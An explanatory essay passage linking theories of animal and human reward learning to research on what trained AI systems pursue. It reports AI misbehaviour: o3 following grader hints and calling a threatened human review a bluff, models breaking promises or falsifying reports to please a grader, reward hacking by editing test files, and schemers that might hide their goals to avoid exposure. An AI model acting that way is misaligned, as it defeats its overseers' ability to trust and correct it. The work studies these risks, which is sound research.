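The same arrangement could explain why rats that had learned to avoid a salt cue approached it as soon as they lacked salt. The cue activates a predictor that forecasts a salty taste whether or not the body lacks salt, but the steering subsystem responds to that forecast differently when it does. In terms of Zhang and colleagues' model, the steering subsystem would supply κ, the factor for bodily need, and the predictor would indicate which taste is coming.

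Thirsty rats, by contrast, did not press a lever more for sugar water until they had drunk it while thirsty. They had learned that the lever produced a drink, and their steering subsystem had an inborn rule that drinking is good when thirsty. But the lever came several steps before the drink, so it may not have activated a predictor of drinking. In that case, the steering subsystem would have had no forecast to apply its rule to.

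In this explanation, as in Dayan's model, inborn circuits have the most influence when the reward is close. Drinking while thirsty helps the rats because it trains the critic, which has thirst as one of its inputs. The critic then assigns a high value to the thought of sugar water whenever the rat is thirsty, even if the drink is some way off.

It is harder to explain why Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats pressed a lever more for salty water when they lacked salt. Doing so requires assuming that a forecast of salt reaches further back than a forecast of sugar water. That may be true, but the account gives no independent reason to expect it.

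### From spiders to admiration

Byrnes's explanation of social drives starts with inborn detectors that respond to signs of other people, such as faces, voices, gait and touch. These detectors switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A short-term predictor can also switch on the flag when the other person is far away.

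The steering subsystem then needs a signal of how the other person feels. Suppose a predictor has learned to forecast a cringe when someone punches you in the stomach. If you see a man take such a punch, the pattern in your cortex partly overlaps with the pattern for your own injury, so the predictor produces a weak cringe signal. Byrnes calls this brief, involuntary response a *transient empathetic simulation*. The flag also briefly turns your attention away from your own bodily feelings, so the steering subsystem can treat a feeling that comes up at that moment as the other person's.

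Another inborn setting represents the other person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure produces positive reward and their suffering negative reward, while an enemy's feelings have the opposite effect. The circuit is often most active when someone makes eye contact or starts a conversation with you, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. So you get a lot of reward when friends feel pleased while thinking about you, and you learn to want them to like and admire you.

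On this account, the steering subsystem responds to something more like "a friend feels pleasure", and no inborn circuit detects "my friend admires me". The learned concept of admiration gains value because it is active when the reward comes. The concepts of amusing the friend or being useful to them might also be active, and they would then compete with admiration for value, as the lights and tones do in a blocking experiment.

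Byrnes defines a *desire* as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. But on this account desires persist only while they predict reward, so they would fail a strict test of whether the concept has become an end. They are more durable than a rat's interest in a tone because thoughts can produce reward. For example, someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward at that moment, although nothing around them has changed.

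*Reward Function Design* describes an extreme case in which a supernatural being offers to buy Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea if Byrnes presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but Byrnes would refuse. The paper's explanation is that the predictor for other people learns only when people are present, so it never learns to ignore distant victims, and the thought of their suffering still produces a negative reward.

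The account also predicts that people will sometimes avoid facing a friend's suffering. If the suffering is unpleasant to think about, they can get relief by helping, but also by looking away or persuading themselves that the friend is fine. Byrnes finds this avoidance less puzzling than the fact that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. They may do so partly because they enjoy imagining how compassionate they would look to others.

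Psychologists at USC Dornsife found that people came to care more about someone whose joy had been linked to their own rewards, and that the effect continued after the rewards stopped. This supports the idea that reward can make another person's feelings matter to us. But if people quickly stop wanting things that no longer predict reward, the effect should have faded. It might have lasted because the person's joy had begun to evoke sympathy, which was itself rewarding.

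### Evidence and objections

Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and short-term predictors, fairly confident about the roles of attention and empathetic simulation, and much less confident about the particular social circuits. The evidence for the steering subsystem is strongest for basic needs. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food more rewarding, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Rodent studies also show that groups of hypothalamic neurons can control innate social reactions.

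Evidence also supports visual detectors in the superior colliculus and learning in the amygdala that uses innate reactions as a teaching signal. The exact locations are less certain. Byrnes thinks some detectors may lie in a small structure next to the colliculus, and some predictors may lie in the shell of the accumbens or in the lateral septum, another forebrain region.

The flag for other people is still hypothetical. Byrnes guesses that it is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by finding an inborn face detector and tracing its connections. It is also unknown how the brain would pause a predictor's learning, though it might use acetylcholine or switch off the error signal. This is a serious gap, because upstream generalisation would not last without the pause.

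Imprinting in geese is perhaps the closest natural example of the proposed mechanism. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a conspicuous object, which is nearly always its mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a predictor during these hours, after which the predictor permanently stops learning. A commenter on Turner's essay calls the general method *proxy matching* and argues that evolution has used it repeatedly to connect inborn circuits with learned ones. Goslings that follow boots fit this explanation well, but a mother's appearance is much simpler to learn than a friend's opinion.

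Another commenter argues that genes specify most goals through signals from inside the body. Animals regulated their food intake and reproduction long before they had a large cortex, so evolution could connect the newer learning system to these older controls. Turner finds this plausible but doesn't see how it would make love for one's family much easier to specify.

Byrnes also defends empathetic simulation partly by elimination, saying there seems to be no other way to build most social instincts. This is weak support, because nativists would reject the assumption that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. Byrnes admits that people could respond by giving up that assumption if nobody could solve the problem.

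### Many drives instead of one estimate

Turner and Quintin Pope instead concluded from the limits of the genome that complex values grow out of simple inborn rewards, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it in a particular context. According to *The heritability of human values*, they were the main developers of this theory, called *shard theory*, which they set out in a series of essays in 2022.

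Suppose a child gets a hug for sharing toys and a sweet for finishing a puzzle. According to shard theory, the child develops one drive to share, which is strongest among playmates, and another to solve puzzles, which is strongest when there is a puzzle on the table. These drives, called *shards*, form instead of a single goal of getting as much reward as possible. If a playmate asks for a piece of the puzzle, both shards become active and compete.

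In Byrnes's account, continual learning pulls desires towards whatever the reward function rewards. Shard theory puts more weight on the drives a person already has, which affect what they experience and so which rewards they receive. *Reward Function Design* gives the example that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be strongly rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change the rewards that alcohol will give them.

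A shard resembles the weights in a program that learns by policy gradient, which guide its choices without predicting reward. Shard theory can therefore easily explain why a drive might outlast the reward that created it. It less easily explains why conditioned reinforcers usually lose their force when rewards stop. The theory also lacks a rule for which of several active concepts gets strengthened.

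*The heritability of human values* uses evidence from behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory, but inherited differences in values would not rule the theory out. Genes could make company or novelty more rewarding for one person than for another, and learning could turn this simple difference into different values.

### What kind of thing reward is

These theories bear on the three views of reward that de Font-Reaulx compares: an inborn signal, the achievement of acquired goals, and evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value. (Philosophers call the first view nativism too, but it concerns inborn rewards and doesn't require inborn concepts.)

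| View of reward | Does explaining new ends lead to a regress? | Does every end become a means to reward? | Would a person choose to wirehead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn signal | No | Yes, if people seek the signal | Yes, if people seek the signal |
| Achievement of acquired goals | Yes | No | Only if the signal were their goal |
| Evidence about basic value | No | All motivation aims at basic value, but not at the signal | Not if they know that the signal is misleading |

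The objections to the first view are strong only if people seek the inborn signal itself. In a discussion of *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes defines the reward function as whatever fills that role in the learning algorithm, and treats what the trained agent wants as a separate question. Most reinforcement learning algorithms produce an agent that maximises reward if the agent has unlimited time in a small world and has explored all of it. In any other situation, the agent may care about something else or not know that the reward exists. For example, a person who avoids an addictive drug is choosing against a reward signal.

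Molinaro and Collins' experiment gives the second view some support, because students learned from goal images almost as they would have from points. But the students adopted those goals because an experimenter asked them to, and their willingness also needs explaining. An inborn desire for approval would explain it and end the regress, but then some reward would not depend on acquired goals. De Font-Reaulx adds that proving a famous mathematical conjecture and eating calories play such different roles in a person's life that it is odd to treat both as the same kind of reward.

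The third view, evidentialism, changes what a learner should do with a reward signal. Suppose each signal r equals the basic value of an outcome plus some random noise. If the learner starts with an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty (variance) of 1, its best new estimate is

estimate = r / (1 + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a variance of 1, a signal of 10 raises the estimate to 5. Suppose the signal comes from a wireheading button. A learner that knows the button's signals carry almost no information about basic value might assign them a noise variance of 99, and the same signal would raise its estimate to only 0.1. A simple temporal-difference learner would keep moving its estimate towards 10. De Font-Reaulx points out that even this simple learner will eventually reach the right values if the signals are correct on average.

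Under evidentialism, people can also change a value by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without any new experience of doughnuts. One commenter on *Reward Function Design* adds that a learner of this kind should hesitate before doing anything irreversible, because later evidence might show it was wrong about what is valuable.

De Font-Reaulx avoids the regress by assuming that basic value never changes and only people's estimates of it do. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size, so it need not correspond to anything in the world. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man called Kurt who optimises for holiness, and argues that we could explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy. But this doesn't explain why Kurt's mind tracks holiness. If genes set that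 target, they would again have to specify something that no inborn detector can recognise.

Addiction is another difficulty for evidentialism. De Font-Reaulx compares an artificial reward signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. Yet many people with an addiction know that the drug acts directly on their brain and still want it intensely. They may discount the signal in their considered judgement while the circuits that produce "wanting" still respond to it. If so, evidentialism may be a better account of how people reason about their values than of everything that motivates them.

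## Tests of what trained AI systems pursue

AI researchers can choose a network's reward function, repeat its whole training with one detail changed, and read and edit every number inside it, none of which anyone can do with a rat. This makes it easier to find out which of several correlated things an agent has learned to pursue, though it is still hard to tell whether the agent pursues that thing for its own sake.

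### Coins, keys and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The game generated new levels automatically, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

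The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that was merely correlated with the intended goal in training. This differs from a lack of skill, which would cause the agent to die or get stuck.

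Every reward in training had followed both reaching the coin and moving right, so the rewards could not teach the agents to prefer one to the other. Rigoli's example of tradition and pleasing one's parents had the same problem. A trainer has to separate the two while the learner is still receiving rewards. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to collect coins anywhere in a level when training varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level.

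In another experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the training algorithm. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this would be a difference in salience.

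A game with keys and chests bears more directly on whether an agent pursues a means as an end. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed its rewards.

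This agent looks like Mill's miser, but its training had stopped, so it may only have had an outdated habit, like the chess program that keeps capturing queens after the rules change.

Different parts of one agent can also learn different goals. In CoinRun, further tests suggested that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have described its behaviour wrongly.

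Success rates can also make an agent appear to pursue a goal when it does not. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a crude program that could only run and jump to the right got it in 55.5%. The small difference could reflect the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters rather than any tendency to look for the coin.

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which improved the agents' results. However, when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Trinh and Nguyen's analysis suggests that the internal state did not represent the coin. If so, these agents never preferred the end of the level to the coin, because a concept cannot gain value in a network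 that does not represent it.

### A network whose cheese could be moved

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that did represent its goal. One of the colleagues was Alex Turner, whose argument about the limits of the genome appeared in the previous section. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner.

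In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers examined the square where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. A statistical model using only three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82% of the time. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path to it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network had several goals, each active in different circumstances. This fits shard theory, in which different situations activate separate drives, although the three distances did not explain many of the mouse's choices.

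The researchers then examined the network's activity about halfway through, where it forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it had been in the same place.

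When Mini and colleagues set one of 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value, the mouse often went to the corresponding spot and ignored the real cheese. The method worked best for spots near the path to the top right corner and could not send the mouse everywhere. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

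These edits show that the network's representation of the cheese helped cause its choices, which a correlation could not have shown. But the edits changed where the network registered the cheese, not its attraction to cheese, so they don't explain that attraction. Similarly, an experimenter could lead a rat to another room by convincing it that its food had moved there, without learning why the rat wants the food.

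### Does reward become the target?

In 2022 Turner argued that trained agents do not, by default, aim at reward. On this view, reward "chisels" habits of computation into a network by strengthening whatever computations produced the successful actions, and these need not involve any idea of reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* repeats Turner's example of a circuit that makes a robot grab any trash near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens the circuit. The trained robot grabs trash, but it may represent nothing except trash and how to pick it up.

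The agents in CoinRun and the maze fit this description. They had learned about directions, places and cheese, and nothing suggests that they represented their scores. But they saw only pictures of a game, so they had little chance to form a concept of a grader. A language model is trained on text about exams, software tests and the training of language models, so the game experiments cannot settle whether it will come to pursue its score.

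There are two main reasons to expect that a trained model might seek reward. First, a model that works out what the grader checks can do well even on a kind of task it has never seen, whereas a circuit for grabbing trash helps only when there is trash to grab. Second, training cannot easily remove this strategy. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that no reward can teach a model to stop trying to get a high reward, since a model that tries and succeeds will score well. Whenever a model notices a conflict between what its developers intend and what the grader rewards, and correctly predicts which action will be rewarded, training strengthens its tendency to follow the grader.

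According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write the expected test results directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems to score well, although this behaviour is not yet fully coherent.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested the tendency with a very simple task. A user asks for an odd or even number, while a tag in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards the other kind. The experimenters gave this task to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. Later versions followed the hint more often. They ignored the hint when the tag referred to a cost or loss, so they were not just copying any number in the prompt. By the end of this training, the model could work out hints written in a programming language that is notoriously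 hard to read.

The late version sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would then review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff. The released version of o3 followed the hints less often, probably because of safety training. It is unclear whether that training removed the tendency or only concealed it.

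Turner's argument shows only that a learner does not necessarily pursue its rewards, so it does not rule out such results. But the odd and even numbers do not prove that o3 sought reward, because a model might treat a strange tag as part of its real instructions.

### Several motives can fit the same training

The *behavioural selection model* offers one explanation for why training records alone cannot settle what a trained system pursues. In this model, a motivation is a computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. It gains influence over the network if those actions cause training to strengthen it. Researchers can therefore ask how well any proposed motivation would do under a particular training process without first working out every action it would produce.

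Suppose developers train a coding agent with a reward equal to the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. An agent with any of at least four kinds of motive could earn the maximum reward.

| Motive | Why it does well in training | Likely response if developers credibly offer a high reward for a harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for its own sake | It aims directly at the score | Accepts |
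| Influence after release | A high score preserves the motive | Declines, to avoid exposure |
| A long-term goal, such as making paperclips | Influence after release will help to achieve the goal | Declines, to avoid exposure |
| A mixture of narrow drives | Between them, the drives cover every case in training | Depends on the drives |

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* classes the pursuit of reward and the pursuit of influence after release as "fitness-seeking", because both aims are close to whatever determines which motives survive. A *schemer* has a long-term goal and scores well in training only as a means to it, so it may behave very differently once it has other ways to achieve that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that researchers who look only for reward-seeking could miss similar motives that carry different risks.

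An agent with the motive that developers intend usually earns less than the maximum reward. For example, if a few tests are wrong, an agent that cares only about working code will fail them, while an agent that cares about passing tests will pass them. Better tests reduce this disadvantage.

Several motives fit training equally well, so other factors must determine which one a model learns. A single general motive may take up less of the network than many special ones, which favours reward-seeking and scheming over a mixture of drives. There are also far more long-term goals that would lead to good training scores than there are kinds of reward-seeking, which favours scheming. But a schemer has to reason from its distant goal to the present task, and training may favour quicker computations. Pretraining also matters, because a model may never discover a high-reward strategy if it tries nothing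 similar early on, so its final behaviour can stay close to what it learned from text. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how small early differences can grow, because the strategies a model tries first get the first rewards.

In this account, a means could also turn into an end. A schemer that keeps getting rewards throughout training never uses the part of its computation that connects reward to its distant goal. That part might disappear, leaving an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. Mill described a similar change in people who first want money for what it buys and later want the money itself. Neither idea has much experimental support so far.

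### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a better test than a hint in a prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that seeks reward should behave differently from one that tries to do what users want when both believe that the grader and the users prefer different things.

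Telling a model in the prompt what the grader rewards does not work well, because capable models often recognise the setup as a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, company memos, textbooks and similar documents. About 4,600 documents covered each preference. They described only what somebody rewards or prefers and never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model had no such behaviour to imitate.

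The documents concerned trivial choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a list comprehension. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it might be seeking reward, but it might also have inferred that users like comprehensions. This ambiguity arose in early experiments. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and it wrote comprehensions.

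Højmark and colleagues therefore taught two copies of each model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

where f is the feature, here comprehensions, and R is the share of solutions that contain it. If the copies write comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their solutions, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always did what users preferred would have a gap of −100 points. In other comparisons, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law took the place of the users.

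A difference in percentages is hard to compare across features, since a feature that already appears in 98% of solutions can rise by only two points. For most comparisons the researchers therefore used log-odds:

gap in log-odds = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

R₁ and R₂ are the two shares above. (A small correction keeps the formula finite when a share is 0 or 1.)

### What the grader gap revealed

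The researchers applied the method to four stages of the same o3 training run, all before any safety training. At each stage they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or the law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises.

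Programming style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a tool that it can get only by promising a supervisor never to use it, so it can finish the task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
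|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In a second task, the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. The late stage again depended much more on the model's beliefs about the grader than the early stage did.

The late model broke its promise only 9% of the time when the documents described a leadership that preferred the task finished, so it mostly acted against its developers' supposed wishes. It also did so in the other condition, where the leadership preferred that it keep its promise and it broke it 87% of the time. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on who it thought was rewarding it. The model had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so they mainly made it more honest.

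A further test used two models trained by Redwood Research that had learned to pass coding tests by altering the test files, a form of *reward hacking*. The first, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The second, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had separately judged that the first model had absorbed the hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so training in one trick seems to have produced a broader concern with the grader.

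### How far to trust the method

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers explain that the original model already favoured the grader and that the training to please users was the least effective of the three. This is plausible, since the user-pleasing model did favour users more than the original had. It also means that changes in the measured gap between grader and users are more trustworthy than the gap's absolute size.

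The documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs, since further training can disturb a model in many ways and the researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after it. Beliefs can also have unexpected effects. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase its abilities if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes concluded that they had already done so, and did badly because it believed it was no longer clever enough.

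A grader gap also depends on whether the new belief comes to mind. Models could often state the grader's preference when asked but did not think of it while programming. In one late o3 example, the model recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. A model might therefore have a large gap because it thinks about graders more often, not because it gives their approval more weight. This difference may not matter much for predicting behaviour, but it does for deciding what training has made valuable to the model. The researchers examined several such explanations for the growth of the gap in o3 and found none sufficient.

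The evidence for growth comes from a single training run of an older model, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents failed. Better models may also learn to recognise planted beliefs. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expected that false documents might stop working on models with a more coherent picture of the world.

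### Approval as an end or as a means

The grader experiment resembles outcome devaluation, except that Højmark and colleagues changed the model's belief about which action would bring approval rather than how much approval was worth. The equivalent experiment on a rat would move the sugar from the left lever to the right. If the rat followed the sugar, that would show it was not attached to the left lever, but not why it wanted sugar.

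The grader gap therefore cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding further training, because both would follow the grader. Devaluing approval would require documents that change what the model believes approval leads to. One copy of the model could learn that graders' verdicts determine how developers retrain it, and another that nobody uses the verdicts. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes a test of this kind, which measures how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it believes graders have power over its long-term goal.

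If a model stopped pleasing graders once they had lost their power, it had probably sought approval as a means to something else. If it continued, it might value approval as an end, but it might also be acting out of habit or failing to recall during the task that the graders had lost their power.

Researchers disagree about what the existing evidence suggests. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers current models more likely to seek approval as an end than as a means, since they seem to please the grader without ulterior motives. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant agreed, because a schemer would be foolish to follow an obvious hint and reveal its misbehaviour. Another replied that a schemer might correctly expect developers to ignore such minor misbehaviour, and that o3's reasoning was too convoluted to support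 either interpretation. This reply is a good reason for doubt, but it also makes the scheming hypothesis very hard to refute, because both cautious and reckless behaviour would be consistent with it.

### Why varied training may favour the grader

In CoinRun, agents learned to pursue the coin when they trained on more varied levels, where it was not always at the right-hand end. *Physics of RL* argues that more varied training could also make language models more likely to pursue reward. Varying their tasks cannot separate success at a task from the grader's approval, because the grader assigns the reward in every task.

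The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives a rough idea of the effect. In Rigoli's example, the feature shared by three traditional customs gained three quarters of the value. If 100 kinds of task each had one unique feature and all shared the feature "the grader approves", the shared feature would gain about 99% of it.

*Physics of RL* works with a policy instead of stored values. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about the grader and those that do not. If p is the share that reason about the grader, then

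expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

where R is the average reward of attempts that reason about the grader and L that of the rest. Training raises p when R is greater than L, at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(R − L), where p is measured in log-odds. Each kind of attempt also improves with practice, so the more common kind improves faster.

Suppose that 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at first, meaning that they reason about the grader. These attempts earn a reward of 0.6 and ordinary attempts earn 0.4, and both kinds learn equally fast from the same amount of practice. With a single task, ordinary attempts get nearly all the practice, so they start earning more while reward-seeking is still at about 1%, and reward-seeking never spreads. With 100 tasks, suppose also that reasoning about the grader carries over fully from one task to the next, while ordinary skills don't carry over at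 all. Reward-seeking then improves with practice on every task. In a simulation of this kind of model, it makes up most attempts after about twice the time ordinary attempts took to overtake it in the single-task case.

The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to become dominant. The relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

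The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that reasoning about the grader helps at first and that it transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The model also sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, adds up the transfer from different tasks, and assumes that practice at a task does not improve attempts that involve reasoning about the grader. This last assumption is unrealistic, since knowing what a test checks doesn't much help someone who can't program. Relaxing it would make reward-seeking more likely in the model.

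Commenters raised other difficulties. One noted that the model leaves out the effort of reasoning about the grader, and that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking. Steve Byrnes objected that the model combines two separate questions, whether an AI system plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. An agent could plan skillfully to satisfy a badly written reward function without considering tampering with the grader.

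Nobody has tested the model on real training runs. The growth of o3's grader gap is consistent with the model, but that run included no comparison between more and less varied training.

### Neurons that track expected success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes neurons in language models that track how likely an answer is to be correct. The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe could do this before the model had written the first word of its answer. It did almost as well when it used less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which the researchers call value neurons.

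Xu and colleagues also estimated how each paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success, by letting the model finish the answer many times from that point. Another small group of neurons tracked these changes. One neuron's activity rose when the model found a crucial step and dropped when the model made a logical mistake. They call these dopamine neurons, by analogy with prediction errors in the brain.

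One model normally solved 75% of a set of mathematical problems. It solved an average of 20% when the researchers silenced the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer at a time, but still solved 75% when they silenced randomly chosen neurons. In one of these layers, silencing the value neurons had little effect on the recall of facts. But some of the silenced neurons may matter for other reasons. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that are unusually active, and describe their causal evidence as preliminary.

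Even if these neurons represent expected success, success may not be the model's goal. A chess commentator can judge a player's chances accurately without caring who wins. Goal-tracking rats also knew that the lever predicted food, but the lever hardly attracted them. And a model that solves fewer problems after losing some neurons may have lost an ability it needs for reasoning, whatever its goal.

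In one experiment, three models wrote four possible versions of each step, a probe scored the versions from the activity of the dopamine neurons, and a program kept the best. On average, the models then solved 72% of the problems, compared with 66% when the program chose at random. Because the program made the choices, this result doesn't show that the signal influences what a model itself chooses. To show that, researchers would have to raise the signal for one of two equally good options and see whether the model then picks that option more often, with its reasoning otherwise intact.

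Some work on representations of the grader comes closer to this. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found such representations in its model Claude Fable 5 and suppressed them, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the changes were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. These representations therefore influenced the model's behaviour, at least in small ways, but suppressing them could not show whether the model valued the grader's approval as an end in itself.

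## Training experiments that change which concept gets the credit

The CoinRun agents went for the coin much more often after researchers moved it away from the end of a few training levels. Developers of language models often cannot separate two concepts so easily. They may not know which concepts occur together in hundreds of thousands of training examples, or may have no examples that contain one concept without the other. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried several other ways to control which concept a reward strengthens.

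### How one reward strengthens several concepts

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training on rewards. Developers usually want a model that scores well but stays close to the one they started with, so they penalise it for drifting away. If training finds the best possible balance, the model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

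π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π* the trained one, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 2, relative to that of an answer with a reward of 0, by about 7.4 if β is 1 but only about 2.7 if β is 2.

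A reward usually reflects several properties of an answer at once, such as its honesty and its tone. Bhalla and colleagues therefore split it into one term per concept:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) × [log c₁(x, y) + log c₂(x, y) + …] + constant

Each c measures how strongly the answer expresses one concept, and the constant depends only on the prompt. Adding the logarithms of numbers corresponds to multiplying the numbers themselves, so each concept multiplies the answer's probability by its own factor.

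Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers flatter the user, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 9. If the flattery term in the reward multiplies these odds by four, they become 4 to 9, and the share of flattering answers rises to 31%. Subtracting the flattery term from the reward cancels the factor of four and returns the share to 10%.

| Part of the flattery term subtracted | Factor on the odds | Answers that flatter |
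|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31% |
| Half | 2 | 18% |
| All | 1 | 10% |
| Twice the term | 1/4 | 3% |

A potential in reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas this subtraction changes it on purpose.

The formula treats the concepts as independent, but often they are not. Suppose a reward favours only politeness and makes each polite answer four times as likely relative to the others. Before training, 10% of answers are polite and flattering, 10% are polite without flattery, and 80% are neither. Training raises the share of polite answers from 20% to 50%, but it also raises the share of flattering ones from 10% to 25%. If the developers then subtract a flattery term of the same size, flattering answers fall to 8% and polite ones to 38%.

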